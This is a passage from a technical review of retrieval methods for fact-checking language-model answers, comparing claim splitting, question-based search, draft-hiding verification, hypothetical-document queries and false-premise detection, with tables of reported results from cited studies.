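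On its own, splitting the claim did not improve the top ten results. The gap between 0.32 and 0.54 overstates the advantage of the hindsight queries, because V and colleagues had used those queries to collect the evidence that counts as relevant. The queries were therefore bound to do well at finding it again.

Every kind of splitting improved the verdicts on conflicting claims, where separating true parts from false ones should help. None improved the verdicts on false claims, even with hindsight. V and colleagues attribute the small overall effect to the judge's poor handling of numbers. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why only conflicting claims benefited.

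### Writing the claims and queries together

A model that splits a sentence in isolation can lose track of what the sentence refers to. JointCQ avoids this by reading the user's question and the whole answer, then writing every claim and a query for each in a single pass. Xu and colleagues include the question because many answers make little sense without it. JointCQ did worse when it searched with the claims instead of the queries.

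To build the training data, the researchers had four small open models answer questions in English and Chinese. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote claims and queries from these answers and checked them against a list of criteria. Each claim had to follow from the question and answer and make sense alone, and the claims together had to cover everything checkable. On the first attempt, the pass rate was 61.8% for making sense alone and above 90% for every other criterion. The researchers repeated the process until they had enough examples, and trained Qwen2.5-14B on 1,800 of them.

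The tests used 1,000 questions and answers from ANAH, half in English and half in Chinese, and 206 from HalluQA, which is in Chinese. Two of the rival systems, FacTool and HaluAgent, also search for evidence. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers from the same model for consistency, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 are general language models.

| System | ANAH accuracy (%) | ANAH F1 | HalluQA accuracy (%) | HalluQA F1 |
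|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.4 | 51.6 | 76.7 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6 | 60.5 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 69.8 | 75.2 | 56.3 | 69.0 |
| FacTool | 71.4 | 76.9 | 56.8 | 46.7 |
| HaluAgent-13B | 70.0 | 69.3 | 78.2 | 83.8 |
| JointCQ | 74.2 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

JointCQ was the most accurate on both sets, but its F1 was barely higher than FacTool's on ANAH and slightly lower than HaluAgent's on HalluQA. It used about 5 model calls per answer, compared with 13 for FacTool.

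Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Performance fell when they trained on unfiltered claims or queries. It fell further when they replaced the trained model with Qwen3-32B, prompted to write the claims and queries in separate steps. They take this as evidence for writing claims and queries together, but Qwen3-32B also wasn't trained on the filtered examples, which could also explain the drop.

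They also compared the judge's verdicts with human labels for 93 claims that the search results could settle, and the two agreed on 91.4%. They conclude that most of the remaining errors arise before the judge reads anything. But the human labelers used the same search results as the judge. If a search returns misleading passages, the person and the judge can agree and both be wrong, so this kind of test can easily miss search errors.

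### Reading a sub-question next to its claim

Another way to deal with missing context is to keep the sub-question short and give the retriever the claim as well. *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking* (Sriram, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a claim that REGN-COV2, an antibody treatment for COVID-19, involves human fetal tissue. One sub-question is "How was REGN-COV2 developed?" Many passages answer that, but the checker needs one that describes what the developers used. An ordinary retriever returned a passage on the right subject that didn't help with the claim, while the retriever that Sriram and colleagues trained returned one describing work with mice.

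For each sub-question, they first searched Bing and cut the results into about 500 overlapping passages. The retriever then ranked the passages against a query *y*, made by joining the claim to the sub-question. Training used passages that help answer the sub-question (*d*⁺) and passages that look relevant but don't (*d*⁻), and raised the value of

$$\frac{e^{\cos(y,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(y,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{\cos(y,d^-)/\tau}}$$

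This fraction approaches 1 when the helpful passage is much closer to the query than any other passage. The constant τ sets how strongly the closest wrong passages count. GPT-4 identified helpful passages in two ways. It judged each passage's relevance directly, and it answered the sub-question from each passage so that the researchers could compare its answer with the annotators'.

On 200 examples from AVeriTeC, the share with a relevant passage ranked first rose from 54% to 62%, and verdict accuracy rose from 54% to 60%. GPT-4 judged relevance with the same prompt that had produced the training labels, so the gain in relevance may partly reflect GPT-4's own tendencies. The gain in accuracy shrinks to two cases in 200 when the baseline is the same retriever with standard training on web-search questions, which already reached 59%.

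Joining the claim to the sub-question also brings back every detail that the sub-question left out. This is useful for REGN-COV2, because "fetal tissue" focuses the search on the relevant aspect of the drug's development. But it would also put Christopher Nolan back into the query for "Who composed the *Star Wars* score?" A checker could join the sub-question to a version of the claim with the disputed detail removed, though Sriram and colleagues did not test that.

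### Lost context, extra searches and errors that add up

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases where a checker was right about a whole text but wrong after splitting it. Some splits had dropped a detail or a logical link such as "because", and others contained vague references, repeated the same fact or changed the meaning. In one example, a passage about the Russian fighter aircraft Su-57 became a list that included "One factor is its performance in combat situations." A search for that sentence could return pages about any weapon. The sentence came from a prompt designed for FActScore, a 2023 checker that splits text as finely as possible. VeriScore's prompt, which keeps only verifiable claims, left out that part of the passage.

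How often this happens depends on the model and on who judges the splits. JointCQ's filter rejected 38% of first attempts because they didn't make sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for answers to veterinary questions, reported problems in only 11 of 120 splits. Five of them slightly changed the meaning and two left a reference unresolved. Correcting all 11 by hand changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 over the 120 splits.

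A part can also be clear but too broad to search with. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) studied searches for documents that have to meet several conditions. The retriever missed the target document less than 1% of the time when it searched with the whole query, and between 3.5% and 12% of the time when it searched with the parts. These were not fact-checking searches, and splitting should do less harm when a claim is made of independent facts, since a different document can settle each one.

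Every part needs at least one search, and models tend to write as many parts as the prompt allows. When *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed up to five sub-questions, the model wrote exactly five for 98.6% of the questions in HotpotQA, although two thirds of the dataset's questions need only two facts.

More parts also mean more chances to go wrong. If a checker supports a claim only when it supports every part, and it is right about each true part 95% of the time, it will accept a true claim with five parts only 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Hu and colleagues put the trade-off in a formula. Splitting improves accuracy when

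$$A(k_d)\,(1-E)\;>\;A(k_o)\,(1-e_r)$$

Here *A*(*k*) is the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, and the parts have a lower complexity (*k_d*) than the original (*k_o*). The term *e_r* is the share of verdicts lost to bad retrieval in a single search, and *E* is the larger share lost to bad retrieval across several searches and to mistakes in the splitting.

Suppose *e_r* is 5% and *E* is 15%. If a weak judge is 60% accurate on whole texts and 75% accurate on parts, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 64%. If a strong judge is 88% accurate on whole texts and 92% accurate on parts, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 84% to 78%. These values are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately.

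### When splitting raises or lowers accuracy

Hu and colleagues' experiments follow the pattern the formula predicts. They compared leaving texts whole with splitting them in three ways, using each part as its own search query, and kept the rest of the checker the same. WiCE consists of single claims, and FELM consists of longer answers from ChatGPT. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the splitting prompts ordered by how many parts they produce.

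| Text | Judge | Whole text | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore (weak) | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck (strong) | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting short claims lowered the strong judge's score by 3 to 9 points, while the weaker judge's score rose by about 2 points with two of the three prompts. On the longer texts, the better prompts raised scores by about 2 points, and splitting into the most parts gave the worst results with both judges. The worst of these, from GPT-4o-mini with the FActScore prompt, rose from 57.9% to 67.0% when a model reviewed its own split and corrected the errors.

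In another test, they joined one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and split the resulting text into a fixed number of parts. For a single sentence, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For eight sentences, it rose from 0.68 without splitting to 0.80 with three parts, then levelled off. They advise using no more parts than the text has sentences.

Other studies also found no general benefit from splitting claims. In *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the strong judge in the table, splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and cost two to four times as much. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the best size for the parts depends on the judge.

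Hu and colleagues split claims only into statements, and every false part still went to the search engine with its false detail in it. They say they didn't explore turning the parts into questions, so the losses they found don't show that splitting a claim into open questions would do harm.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested splitting without a search. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and human annotators labelled each part and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the original claims. Given each whole claim with all its evidence, it had an average F1 of 0.564 across true and false claims. The table shows the scores after splitting.

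| Labels given for the parts | Each part with its own evidence | All the evidence repeated for each part |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| Labels predicted by the same model | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| No labels | 0.549 | 0.581 |

The model's score improved by a statistically reliable amount only when it had both the right evidence and the right answer for each part, which no real checker has. With hand-picked evidence but no answers, it scored slightly lower than it did on the whole claim. The figures for predicted labels come from a smaller test set, so 0.596 may not be a real improvement, but the drop to 0.434 is too large to dismiss. Akhter and colleagues also tried repeated evidence without labels on MMM-Fact, a collection of fact-checked claims from many fields, and F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688.

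In these results, splitting helped only when each part came with its own evidence, which makes the search more important. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a model to split claims well, and still found that errors in retrieval and judging limited the results. It also found that when the model did not split a statement with several parts, the judge sometimes accepted the whole statement on evidence for only one part.

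Explicit splitting may not be necessary with newer models. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) has a small model, Qwen3-4B, plan its own web searches after considering different aspects of the claim. ClaimCheck gave the right verdict on 76.4% of AVeriTeC's development claims, compared with 72.4% for InFact, which uses the much larger GPT-4o and splits each claim into as many as ten questions. The two systems also search different sources, so the gap can't be attributed to the difference in splitting. Qwen3 also often broke the claim into parts in its reasoning before writing queries, so ClaimCheck didn't avoid splitting entirely.

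## Searching from the question the model was asked

When a claim comes from a model's answer to a user, the checker can search with the user's question. The user wrote it before the model answered, so it can't contain an error that the answer introduced. The checker also doesn't have to guess which detail of the claim might be wrong, because no part of the claim goes into the query.

For a simple question, such as "Who composed the score for *Star Wars*?", searching with the original question is the same as using a general query. The two differ when the question takes several steps to answer, like KnowHalu's example, which describes *Star Wars* without naming it.

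### From the question to a verdict

Suppose a user asks "Where was the Peace of Westphalia signed?" and the model answers "Peking, China". The check could go as follows:

1. The checker sends the question to the retriever and leaves the answer out. When Zhang and colleagues searched Wikipedia with this exact question, both of the top two passages named Osnabrück and Münster.
2. A language model reads the question and the passages, but not the claim, and writes its own answer, "Osnabrück and Münster".
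3. The judge compares this answer with the claim. Peking is neither city, and the passages leave no room for a third signing place, so the verdict is "refuted".

If the passages don't answer the question, the verdict is "not enough information".

The comparison is harder when a question has several right answers. One question in *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for Generative Question Answering* (Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2023) is who sang "Delta Dawn". Alexander Harvey recorded it first, and both Tanya Tucker and Helen Reddy had hits with it. If the model's answer is Reddy and the checker finds Tucker, the answers differ but both are right. A mismatch alone doesn't show that the claim is wrong, so the judge has to check whether the evidence rules it out.

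The question can also be too vague to retrieve evidence that settles the claim. Another user asked for the population of Bartholomew County, Indiana, without giving a year. The model gave a figure for 2019, but the search returned one for 2015. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, accepted the 2015 figure as support for the model's answer because it was smaller and populations can grow.

### Adding the answer to the question

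A checker can search with the question alone, add the model's answer to it, or have a model write a new query from the question, the claim and the surrounding text.

| Query | Example | Contains the false detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Where was the Peace of Westphalia signed? | No |
| Question and answer | Where was the Peace of Westphalia signed? The Peace of Westphalia was signed in Peking, China. | Yes |
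| New query written from question, claim and context | Which cities hosted the signing of the Peace of Westphalia? | Depends on what the model writes |

Joining the question to the answer brings the false detail back, but it can also give the true details more weight. With the invented word weights used earlier for the Peking search, the Westphalia passage scored 6 points on the specific query and the Peking passage scored 8. The joined query in the table contains "peace", "Westphalia" and "signed" twice and "Peking" and "China" once. If the retriever counts repeated words, the Westphalia passage scores 12 and the Peking passage 9. If the model had answered with just "Peking, China", no words would repeat and the Peking passage would still score higher.

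Huo and colleagues tested joined queries on 6,980 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine questions with over 8 million passages. GPT-3.5 answered each question, the system searched with the question and answer together, and GPT-3.5 then judged whether the top passage supported its answer. One version searched with BM25, and another used a slower pipeline of neural retrievers and rerankers. A third had GPT-3.5 summarise the pipeline's top three passages.

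The paper reports that these judgments were over 80% accurate, but most of the answers had support, so a judge could score well while missing many of the unsupported ones. Huo and colleagues also checked 100 "supported" and 100 "unsupported" verdicts by hand for each kind of evidence. Scaling those samples up gives a rough estimate of how many unsupported answers the judge caught. An answer counted as unsupported if the evidence didn't support all of it, even if the answer was true.

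| Evidence | Answers judged supported | Unsupported answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Top passage, BM25 | 95.6% | 15% |
| Top passage, neural pipeline | 93.9% | 24% |
| Summary of the pipeline's top three | 92.0% | 36% |
| Passages people had marked as relevant to the question | 83.9% | 32% |

These percentages leave out cases where GPT-3.5 labeled the answer or the passage as not addressing the question. This filter removed 62% of cases for BM25 and 42% for the neural pipeline, often wrongly. Of 100 passages from the neural pipeline that GPT-3.5 had rejected as not answering the question, 62 did answer it.

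Huo and colleagues did not search with the question alone. The closest comparison is the last row, where people had chosen the passages for their relevance to the question without seeing GPT-3.5's answer. Those passages supported the answers less often, which Huo and colleagues count in favour of joined queries. But a search that includes the answer will find passages that resemble it, whether the answer is true or false, and they didn't record which answers were false.

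A second experiment split each answer into statements and searched for each one. According to the paper's abstract, the query was the statement alone, but according to its list of steps, the query was the statement joined to the original question. The results therefore can't show what adding the question does.

They do include a search that probably went wrong because of details in the claim. The claim was that American dentists earn $120,000 to $200,000 a year on average, and the top passage was about the pay of forensic pathologists. It contained both of the claim's figures, which may be why it ranked so high. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim "contradictory" while explaining that the passage was irrelevant. Such errors were common. Only 61 of 100 "contradictory" verdicts were correct with the neural pipeline, and 48 with BM25.

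### Queries written from the question, claim and context

VTG, a system for writing answers with citations, starts from the original question and writes new queries only when it needs them. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Evolving Memory and Self-Reflection*, describe the process:

1. VTG searches with the original question and keeps the top five passages.
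2. The language model writes one claim and cites passages for it.
3. A second model checks whether the cited passages support the claim, and if they don't, whether all the stored passages together do.
4. If there is still no support, the language model receives the original question, the answer so far and the claim, and writes several questions that could help verify the claim. VTG searches with these, then has the model write the claim again.

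The original question and the earlier text help the model work out what a pronoun in the claim refers to. But the prompt doesn't include an instruction to leave out the disputed detail, so the model could still write "Was the Peace of Westphalia signed in Peking?"

Sun and colleagues tested the last step on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA using Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When VTG searched with the claim instead of the generated questions, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 25.6% to 21.4%. The F1 score for citations fell from 52.32 to 43.62.

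This is a useful test because VTG runs these searches only for claims that its stored passages don't support, which should include most of the hallucinated ones. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the false detail. VTG generated up to four questions per claim and retrieved two passages for each, so the questions may have helped simply by finding more evidence. They may also have helped by replacing pronouns with names.

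### Hiding the first answer from the model that checks it

Keeping the claim out of the query doesn't help much if the claim is still in the context of the model that answers the question. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence of how much this matters. In the Chain-of-Verification method, a model writes a draft, plans verification questions about it, answers them from memory, and revises the draft. If the draft says that the Mexican–American War lasted from 1846 to 1848, one question might be when the war started and ended.

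In the "joint" version, the model plans and answers the questions in one prompt that contains the draft. In the "two-step" version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The "factored" version gives each question its own prompt, so the model can't see its other answers either. The "factor and revise" version adds a prompt in which the model compares each answer with the draft before rewriting it.

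The table shows the results with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. For biographies, the score is the percentage of facts that an automatic checker found supported. For lists, it is the percentage of correct items in the model's answers to 55 requests, such as naming some Mexican animated horror films.

| Version | Draft visible when answering? | Biographies | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | 55.9 | 12 |
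| Joint | Yes | 60.8 | 15 |
| Two-step | No | not tested | 21 |
| Factored | No | 63.7 | 22 |
| Factor and revise | Not until the comparison | 71.4 | not tested |

Hiding the draft improved both scores, which fits Dhuliawala and colleagues' explanation that a model tends to repeat a hallucination in its context. The biographies improved even more when the model compared its answers with the draft as a separate step. They also became shorter, averaging 12.3 facts instead of 16.6. Multiplying these averages by the scores suggests that the average biography lost about four false facts and less than one true one.

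The wording of the questions also mattered when the draft was hidden. On the lists, 22% of items were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. When the draft was visible, both figures were 15%. The differences are small, but they make sense, because a model that can see the draft reads its false details even if the question leaves them out.

ChatGPT showed the same weakness when Dhuliawala and colleagues asked about Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister. It correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked for his date of birth, but answered yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957.

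Chain-of-Verification doesn't search for documents, so these results are about how a false detail affects what a model writes, not how a retriever ranks passages. They support hiding the claim from the model that reads the passages and answers the question. They also help explain why general queries worked better than specific ones in KnowHalu's tests even when both were paired with the same passage.

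A model that relies on memory can also confirm its own mistake, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) compared having a model check its answers from memory with having it check them using Google. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, checking from memory raised ChatGPT's exact-match score only from 32.7% to 33.1%, while checking with Google raised it to 40.3%. The model could see its first answer when it wrote its searches, so hiding that answer might have helped further.

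More recent work has trained models to check their own answers in this way. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) built training examples in which a model answers a question, answers a related check question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, the model is trained to abstain. This reduced hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3% across several small and mid-sized models, but the models also withheld some correct answers. On a set of trivia questions, the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, withheld 9% to 17% of the answers it would otherwise have gotten right, depending on the version of the training.

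### Claims the question never asked about

The original question is a good query for the claim that answers it, but often not for the other claims in a long answer. One user in Huo and colleagues' data asked how Van Gogh painted. The model's answer mentioned thick paint, strong colours, working outdoors and drawing on personal emotions. The retrieved passage supported only the claim about thick paint, yet GPT-3.5 marked the whole answer as supported.

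The problem grows as an answer gets longer. Sun and colleagues compared the sentences in their models' answers and found that sentences further apart were less similar. An answer about the health benefits of coffee, for example, may go on to describe the effects of drinking too much. Passages about the benefits may not mention those effects, so the checker needs separate questions for the later claims. It has to generate these questions from the claims themselves, so the questions can contain the model's errors.

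Sometimes there is no specific question to search with. A user may ask for a biography, which makes a poor query for any particular date in it, or paste in an article of unknown origin. A checker could have a model write a question that the text would answer, but the model would be working from text that already contains the hallucination and could copy the false detail. Even a user's own question may need rewriting, since one like "And when did he die?" is useless as a query without the earlier conversation.

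### When the question assumes something false

Searching with the question avoids errors in the model's answer, but the question may contain the user's own errors. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) includes the question "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?", which assumes that they came from China. The neutral version is "Where did fortune cookies originate?" In a conversation, the false assumption can also come from the model's earlier answer. If the model says that Christopher Nolan composed the *Star Wars* score and the user asks what else Nolan composed, the new question assumes that the hallucination is true.

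A checker can try to detect such false premises before it searches for the answer. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, tested this on questions about films and other art, such as whether Hercules is a cast member of a *Lord of the Rings* film. (This question is about the false detail but doesn't assume it, so it is closer to a specific query.) Their system retrieved facts from a database and used GPT-3.5 to decide whether the question contained a false premise.

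In one set-up, the system used the original question both to search and to judge. It was 91.11% accurate but caught only 37.78% of the false premises. Its accuracy was high because the system accepted every sound question, and the figures imply that about six in seven were sound. A system that accepted every question would have been about 86% accurate.

Qin and colleagues then rewrote each question as a logical statement, such as Nominated("The Return of the King", "Academy Award for Best Director"). This statement still contains the disputed detail, and using it only for the search changed nothing. Using it for the judgment as well doubled the share of false premises caught, to 75.56%, but the system rejected 20% of the sound questions and its accuracy fell to 79.37%.

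A revised version of the paper reports very different results for the set-up with original questions, which caught 88.89% of false premises and rejected 13.33% of sound questions. The earlier figures are therefore better evidence that accuracy can be misleading than of how well the method works.

Rejecting sound questions does more damage in ordinary use, where most questions are sound. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, examined 100 real questions to chatbots and found a false premise in about 13%. They also compared methods for detecting false premises across four datasets and five model families. Methods that did better on questions with false premises generally did worse on the rest. When the researchers weighted the scores to match the 13% rate, simply answering the question scored best.

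They traced the problem to the step that checks each premise. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93.7% of false premises in a set of questions built from Wikidata, but accepted only 76.3% of true ones. On questions about cancer, it accepted just 31% of true premises. At the Wikidata rates, with one premise per question, 1,000 ordinary questions would produce about 122 correct warnings and 206 false ones.

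More evidence did not reliably help. Gemini accepted 74.0% of the true premises in the Wikidata set without any passages, but 67.7% with four retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues found that the checkers tended to reject premises they couldn't verify, treating missing evidence as a refutation. A checker that searches from the original question would raise fewer false alarms if it challenged a premise only when a passage contradicted it.

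## When an incorrect text still retrieves the right documents

Some search systems deliberately search with text that a language model wrote from memory, including any errors in it. They often find better documents this way than with the user's question, so a false detail in the query doesn't always make a search fail.

### Hypothetical documents

The best-known method of this kind is HyDE, which Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. HyDE gives a model the question with an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question". The model answers from memory, and its answer, called a hypothetical document, serves as the search query. An encoder turns this document into a vector, and the retriever returns the real passages with the closest vectors. The hypothetical document can contain factual errors, but it is used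 only to find real documents.

To reduce the influence of any single draft, the model can write several and average their vectors with that of the question. For a question *q*, drafts *d*₁ to *d*ₙ and an encoder *f*, the search vector is

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{n+1}\left(f(q)+\sum_{k=1}^{n}f(d_k)\right)$$

If one draft of eight names the wrong city, its vector makes up only a ninth of the average. But averaging doesn't help if all eight name the same wrong city.

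A partly wrong draft can retrieve the right documents because most of it is about the right subject and uses its vocabulary. In the earlier Peking search, which used invented word weights, the Westphalia passage scored 6 and the Peking passage scored 8. Suppose a model writes a whole paragraph about the Peace of Westphalia that still says it was signed in Peking, but also mentions the Habsburgs, the Thirty Years' War and 1648. If those terms add 12 points to the Westphalia passage and none to the Peking passage, the Westphalia passage ranks first, 18 to 8.

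Gao and colleagues give another reason. They expect the encoder to lose the invented details and keep the general subject, because a vector can hold only limited information. They didn't test this by comparing accurate drafts with inaccurate ones, and it can't be entirely true, because dense retrievers respond strongly to exact names.

HyDE still improved retrieval. On a set of web-search questions from 2019, the dense retriever Contriever scored 44.5 for NDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) with the question alone and 61.3 with HyDE. BM25 scored 50.6. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, HyDE raised Contriever's score from 64.9 to 69.1.

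The size of the gain depended on the model that wrote the drafts. On the web-search questions, HyDE scored 48.9 with an 11-billion-parameter model and 61.3 with GPT-3. Contriever also had a lot of room for improvement because its developers hadn't trained it on questions paired with relevant passages. After such training, it scored 62.1 without HyDE. Adding drafts from the smaller model lowered that score to 60.2, while adding drafts from GPT-3 raised it to 67.4.

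### Searching with a sentence the model has not checked

FLARE searches while a model is writing, using a much shorter draft, the model's next sentence. Jiang and colleagues compared this with searching from the last sentence already written. Both versions searched before every sentence and used the whole sentence as the query. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching with the unchecked next sentence got 48.8% of the final answers exactly right, compared with 39.0% for the previous sentence. On ASQA, with a hint about how each question was ambiguous, the figures were 45.9% and 42.5%.

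The previous sentence is no more likely to be false than the next one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it makes a weaker query because it often describes a different person or relation from the one the model needs to look up next. Searching once with the user's question scored 39.4%, almost the same as searching with the previous sentence. The unchecked next sentence was therefore a useful query mainly because it was about the right person or relation. Deleting its doubtful words added only about two points.

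The comparison doesn't show how well the false sentences worked as search queries. Jiang and colleagues report only the accuracy of the final answers, and some of the drafts must have been correct. A method can gain ten points on average and still fail whenever the draft names the wrong university.

### Tentative words alongside the question

*Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues, 2026) describes SARDI, a system that searches with words the model may be about to discard. A diffusion language model drafts a whole answer at once and revises it over several rounds. In each round, it predicts a word for every unfinished position and keeps only the words with confidence above a threshold. SARDI adds the predicted words to the user's question and searches again before the next round.

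Their example is the question of which city has the museum that displays the *Mona Lisa*. A search with the question finds a passage that places the painting in the Louvre. "Louvre" then appears in the draft, and the next search finds a passage that places the Louvre in Paris. Every query includes the question, so its true details still help guide the search when the early predictions are wrong.

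Jünger and colleagues also varied how confident the model had to be before a word could enter the query. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Test set | One search with the question | SARDI, only words with confidence of at least 0.9 | SARDI, all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.7 | 54.0 | 59.1 |
| HotpotQA | 39.9 | 44.1 | 48.7 |
| MuSiQue | 11.1 | 14.7 | 20.6 |
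| SynthWorlds | 14.4 | 16.9 | 21.7 |

Including the doubtful words added about five points on every set. On a fifth set, CofCA, SARDI scored 44.9% against 43.4% for a single search, a difference within the margin of error.

This seems to contradict FLARE, which did slightly better without its low-probability words. Several differences could explain this. SARDI's query always includes the question, while FLARE's is only the draft sentence. SARDI also searches again in every round, so a wrong word can disappear from the next query. And it searches with the question before it predicts anything, so many of its tentative words probably come from retrieved passages. That would also explain the gain on SynthWorlds, whose made-up facts can't have been in the model's training data.

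The gains came almost entirely from multi-step questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose from 16.6% to 45.3% for questions that chain two facts, but fell by a point for simple comparisons, where one search was enough. An ordinary language model that searched again after every word reached 58.8% on the same set, so the tentative words mainly helped the diffusion model find the evidence sooner. Jünger and colleagues had to fine-tune the diffusion model to write out its reasoning, and gave the ordinary model the same training. They didn't count how many of the tentative words were false.

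In the same tests, a version of FLARE did worse than a single search on HotpotQA (37.3% against 40.3%) and on CofCA (32.4% against 41.0%). Jünger and colleagues attribute this to ordinary models writing from left to right, where an early mistake can lead to others and produce a hallucinated query. However, they describe this version as searching with the low-confidence phrases, which are the words Jiang and colleagues removed from their queries.

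### Whether the model already knew the answer

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, ask whether hypothetical documents improve retrieval because the models that write them are reproducing facts from their training data. If so, the method would help least with recent or obscure claims.

They tested seven models on claims from FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC. Each model wrote a passage to verify the claim, and the system searched with the claim and the passage together. They used HyDE with Contriever and a similar method, Query2doc, with BM25. Query2doc repeats the claim five times and adds the passage. GPT-4o-mini then compared every sentence of the passage, except copies of the claim, with the annotated evidence. A passage counted as matched if the evidence implied at least one of these sentences.

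Most of the passages written for FEVER were matched, and the share was highest, at 83.5%, when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The table shows percentage recall for the top five results with that model.

| Data and method | Claim alone | Claim and passage, all claims | Matched passages | Unmatched passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
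| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the methods helped consistently only when the passage contained facts from the evidence. When the claim is false, such a passage may state the correct fact, which makes it a better query than the claim. For example, a model asked to verify that Christopher Nolan composed the *Star Wars* score might well write a paragraph about John Williams, the actual composer.

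The figures for unmatched passages don't show that those passages made the search worse. The first column covers all claims, while the last covers only claims for which the model failed to produce the evidence. Those claims are probably about more obscure subjects and harder to search for by any method. If searching with the claim alone found only 15% of the evidence for them, a score of 23.4 would be an improvement, but Yoon and colleagues don't report how much it found for that group.

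The pattern also varied between models. With HyDE on FEVER, unmatched passages from four of the seven models scored higher than the claim alone (26.8), and Llama 3.1 70B's scored highest (30.4). With Query2doc, unmatched passages from all seven models scored lower than the claim alone on both FEVER and SciFact. An unmatched passage may also contain true facts that the annotators didn't use, so it isn't necessarily false.

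Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, using questions instead of claims. They tested whether Llama 3 8B could answer each question, then measured search quality with and without a generated passage, separately for the questions it could answer and those it couldn't. The table shows the change in NDCG@10, on a scale of 0 to 100, from adding the passage to the question.

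| Questions and retriever | Model knew the answer | Model did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BM25 | +9.44 | +7.42 |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | +2.52 | −2.34 |
| MS MARCO, BM25 | +4.00 | −1.13 |
| MS MARCO, Contriever | −8.24 | −14.10 |

The first row is the best evidence here that a wrong text can be a good query. The model's passage improved BM25 nearly as much when the model didn't know the answer as when it did. But the other rows show that this doesn't hold for every retriever or question set. The split between known and unknown answers is also approximate, because a correct answer to a Natural Questions item counted as wrong if its wording differed from the reference.

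These results matter for a checker because a hallucinated claim is often a sign that the model lacks the correct information. If the same model writes the hypothetical document, it may repeat the error. A different model could write the document from the original question, which would at least keep the claim out of the prompt.

### Supporting and refuting passages for the same claim

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, deliberately slanted the hypothetical documents. They ran a checker called HerO on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, with Llama 3.1 8B at every step. For each claim, the model wrote supporting, refuting and balanced passages. The checker ran a separate search and gave a separate verdict for each version.

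Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two sets of results by dividing the number of documents in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was lowest between the supporting and refuting versions, at 0.42, and highest between the refuting and balanced ones, at 0.56. They describe about half of the documents as unique to each version, but that overstates the difference. If the sets are equal in size, an overlap of 0.42 means they share about 59% of their documents, and 0.56 means about 72%.

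The verdicts changed much less. With its usual prompt, HerO marked 28.4% of claims as supported and 66.8% as refuted. With supporting passages, 20 claims (4 percentage points) moved from refuted to supported. With refuting or balanced passages, no label's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

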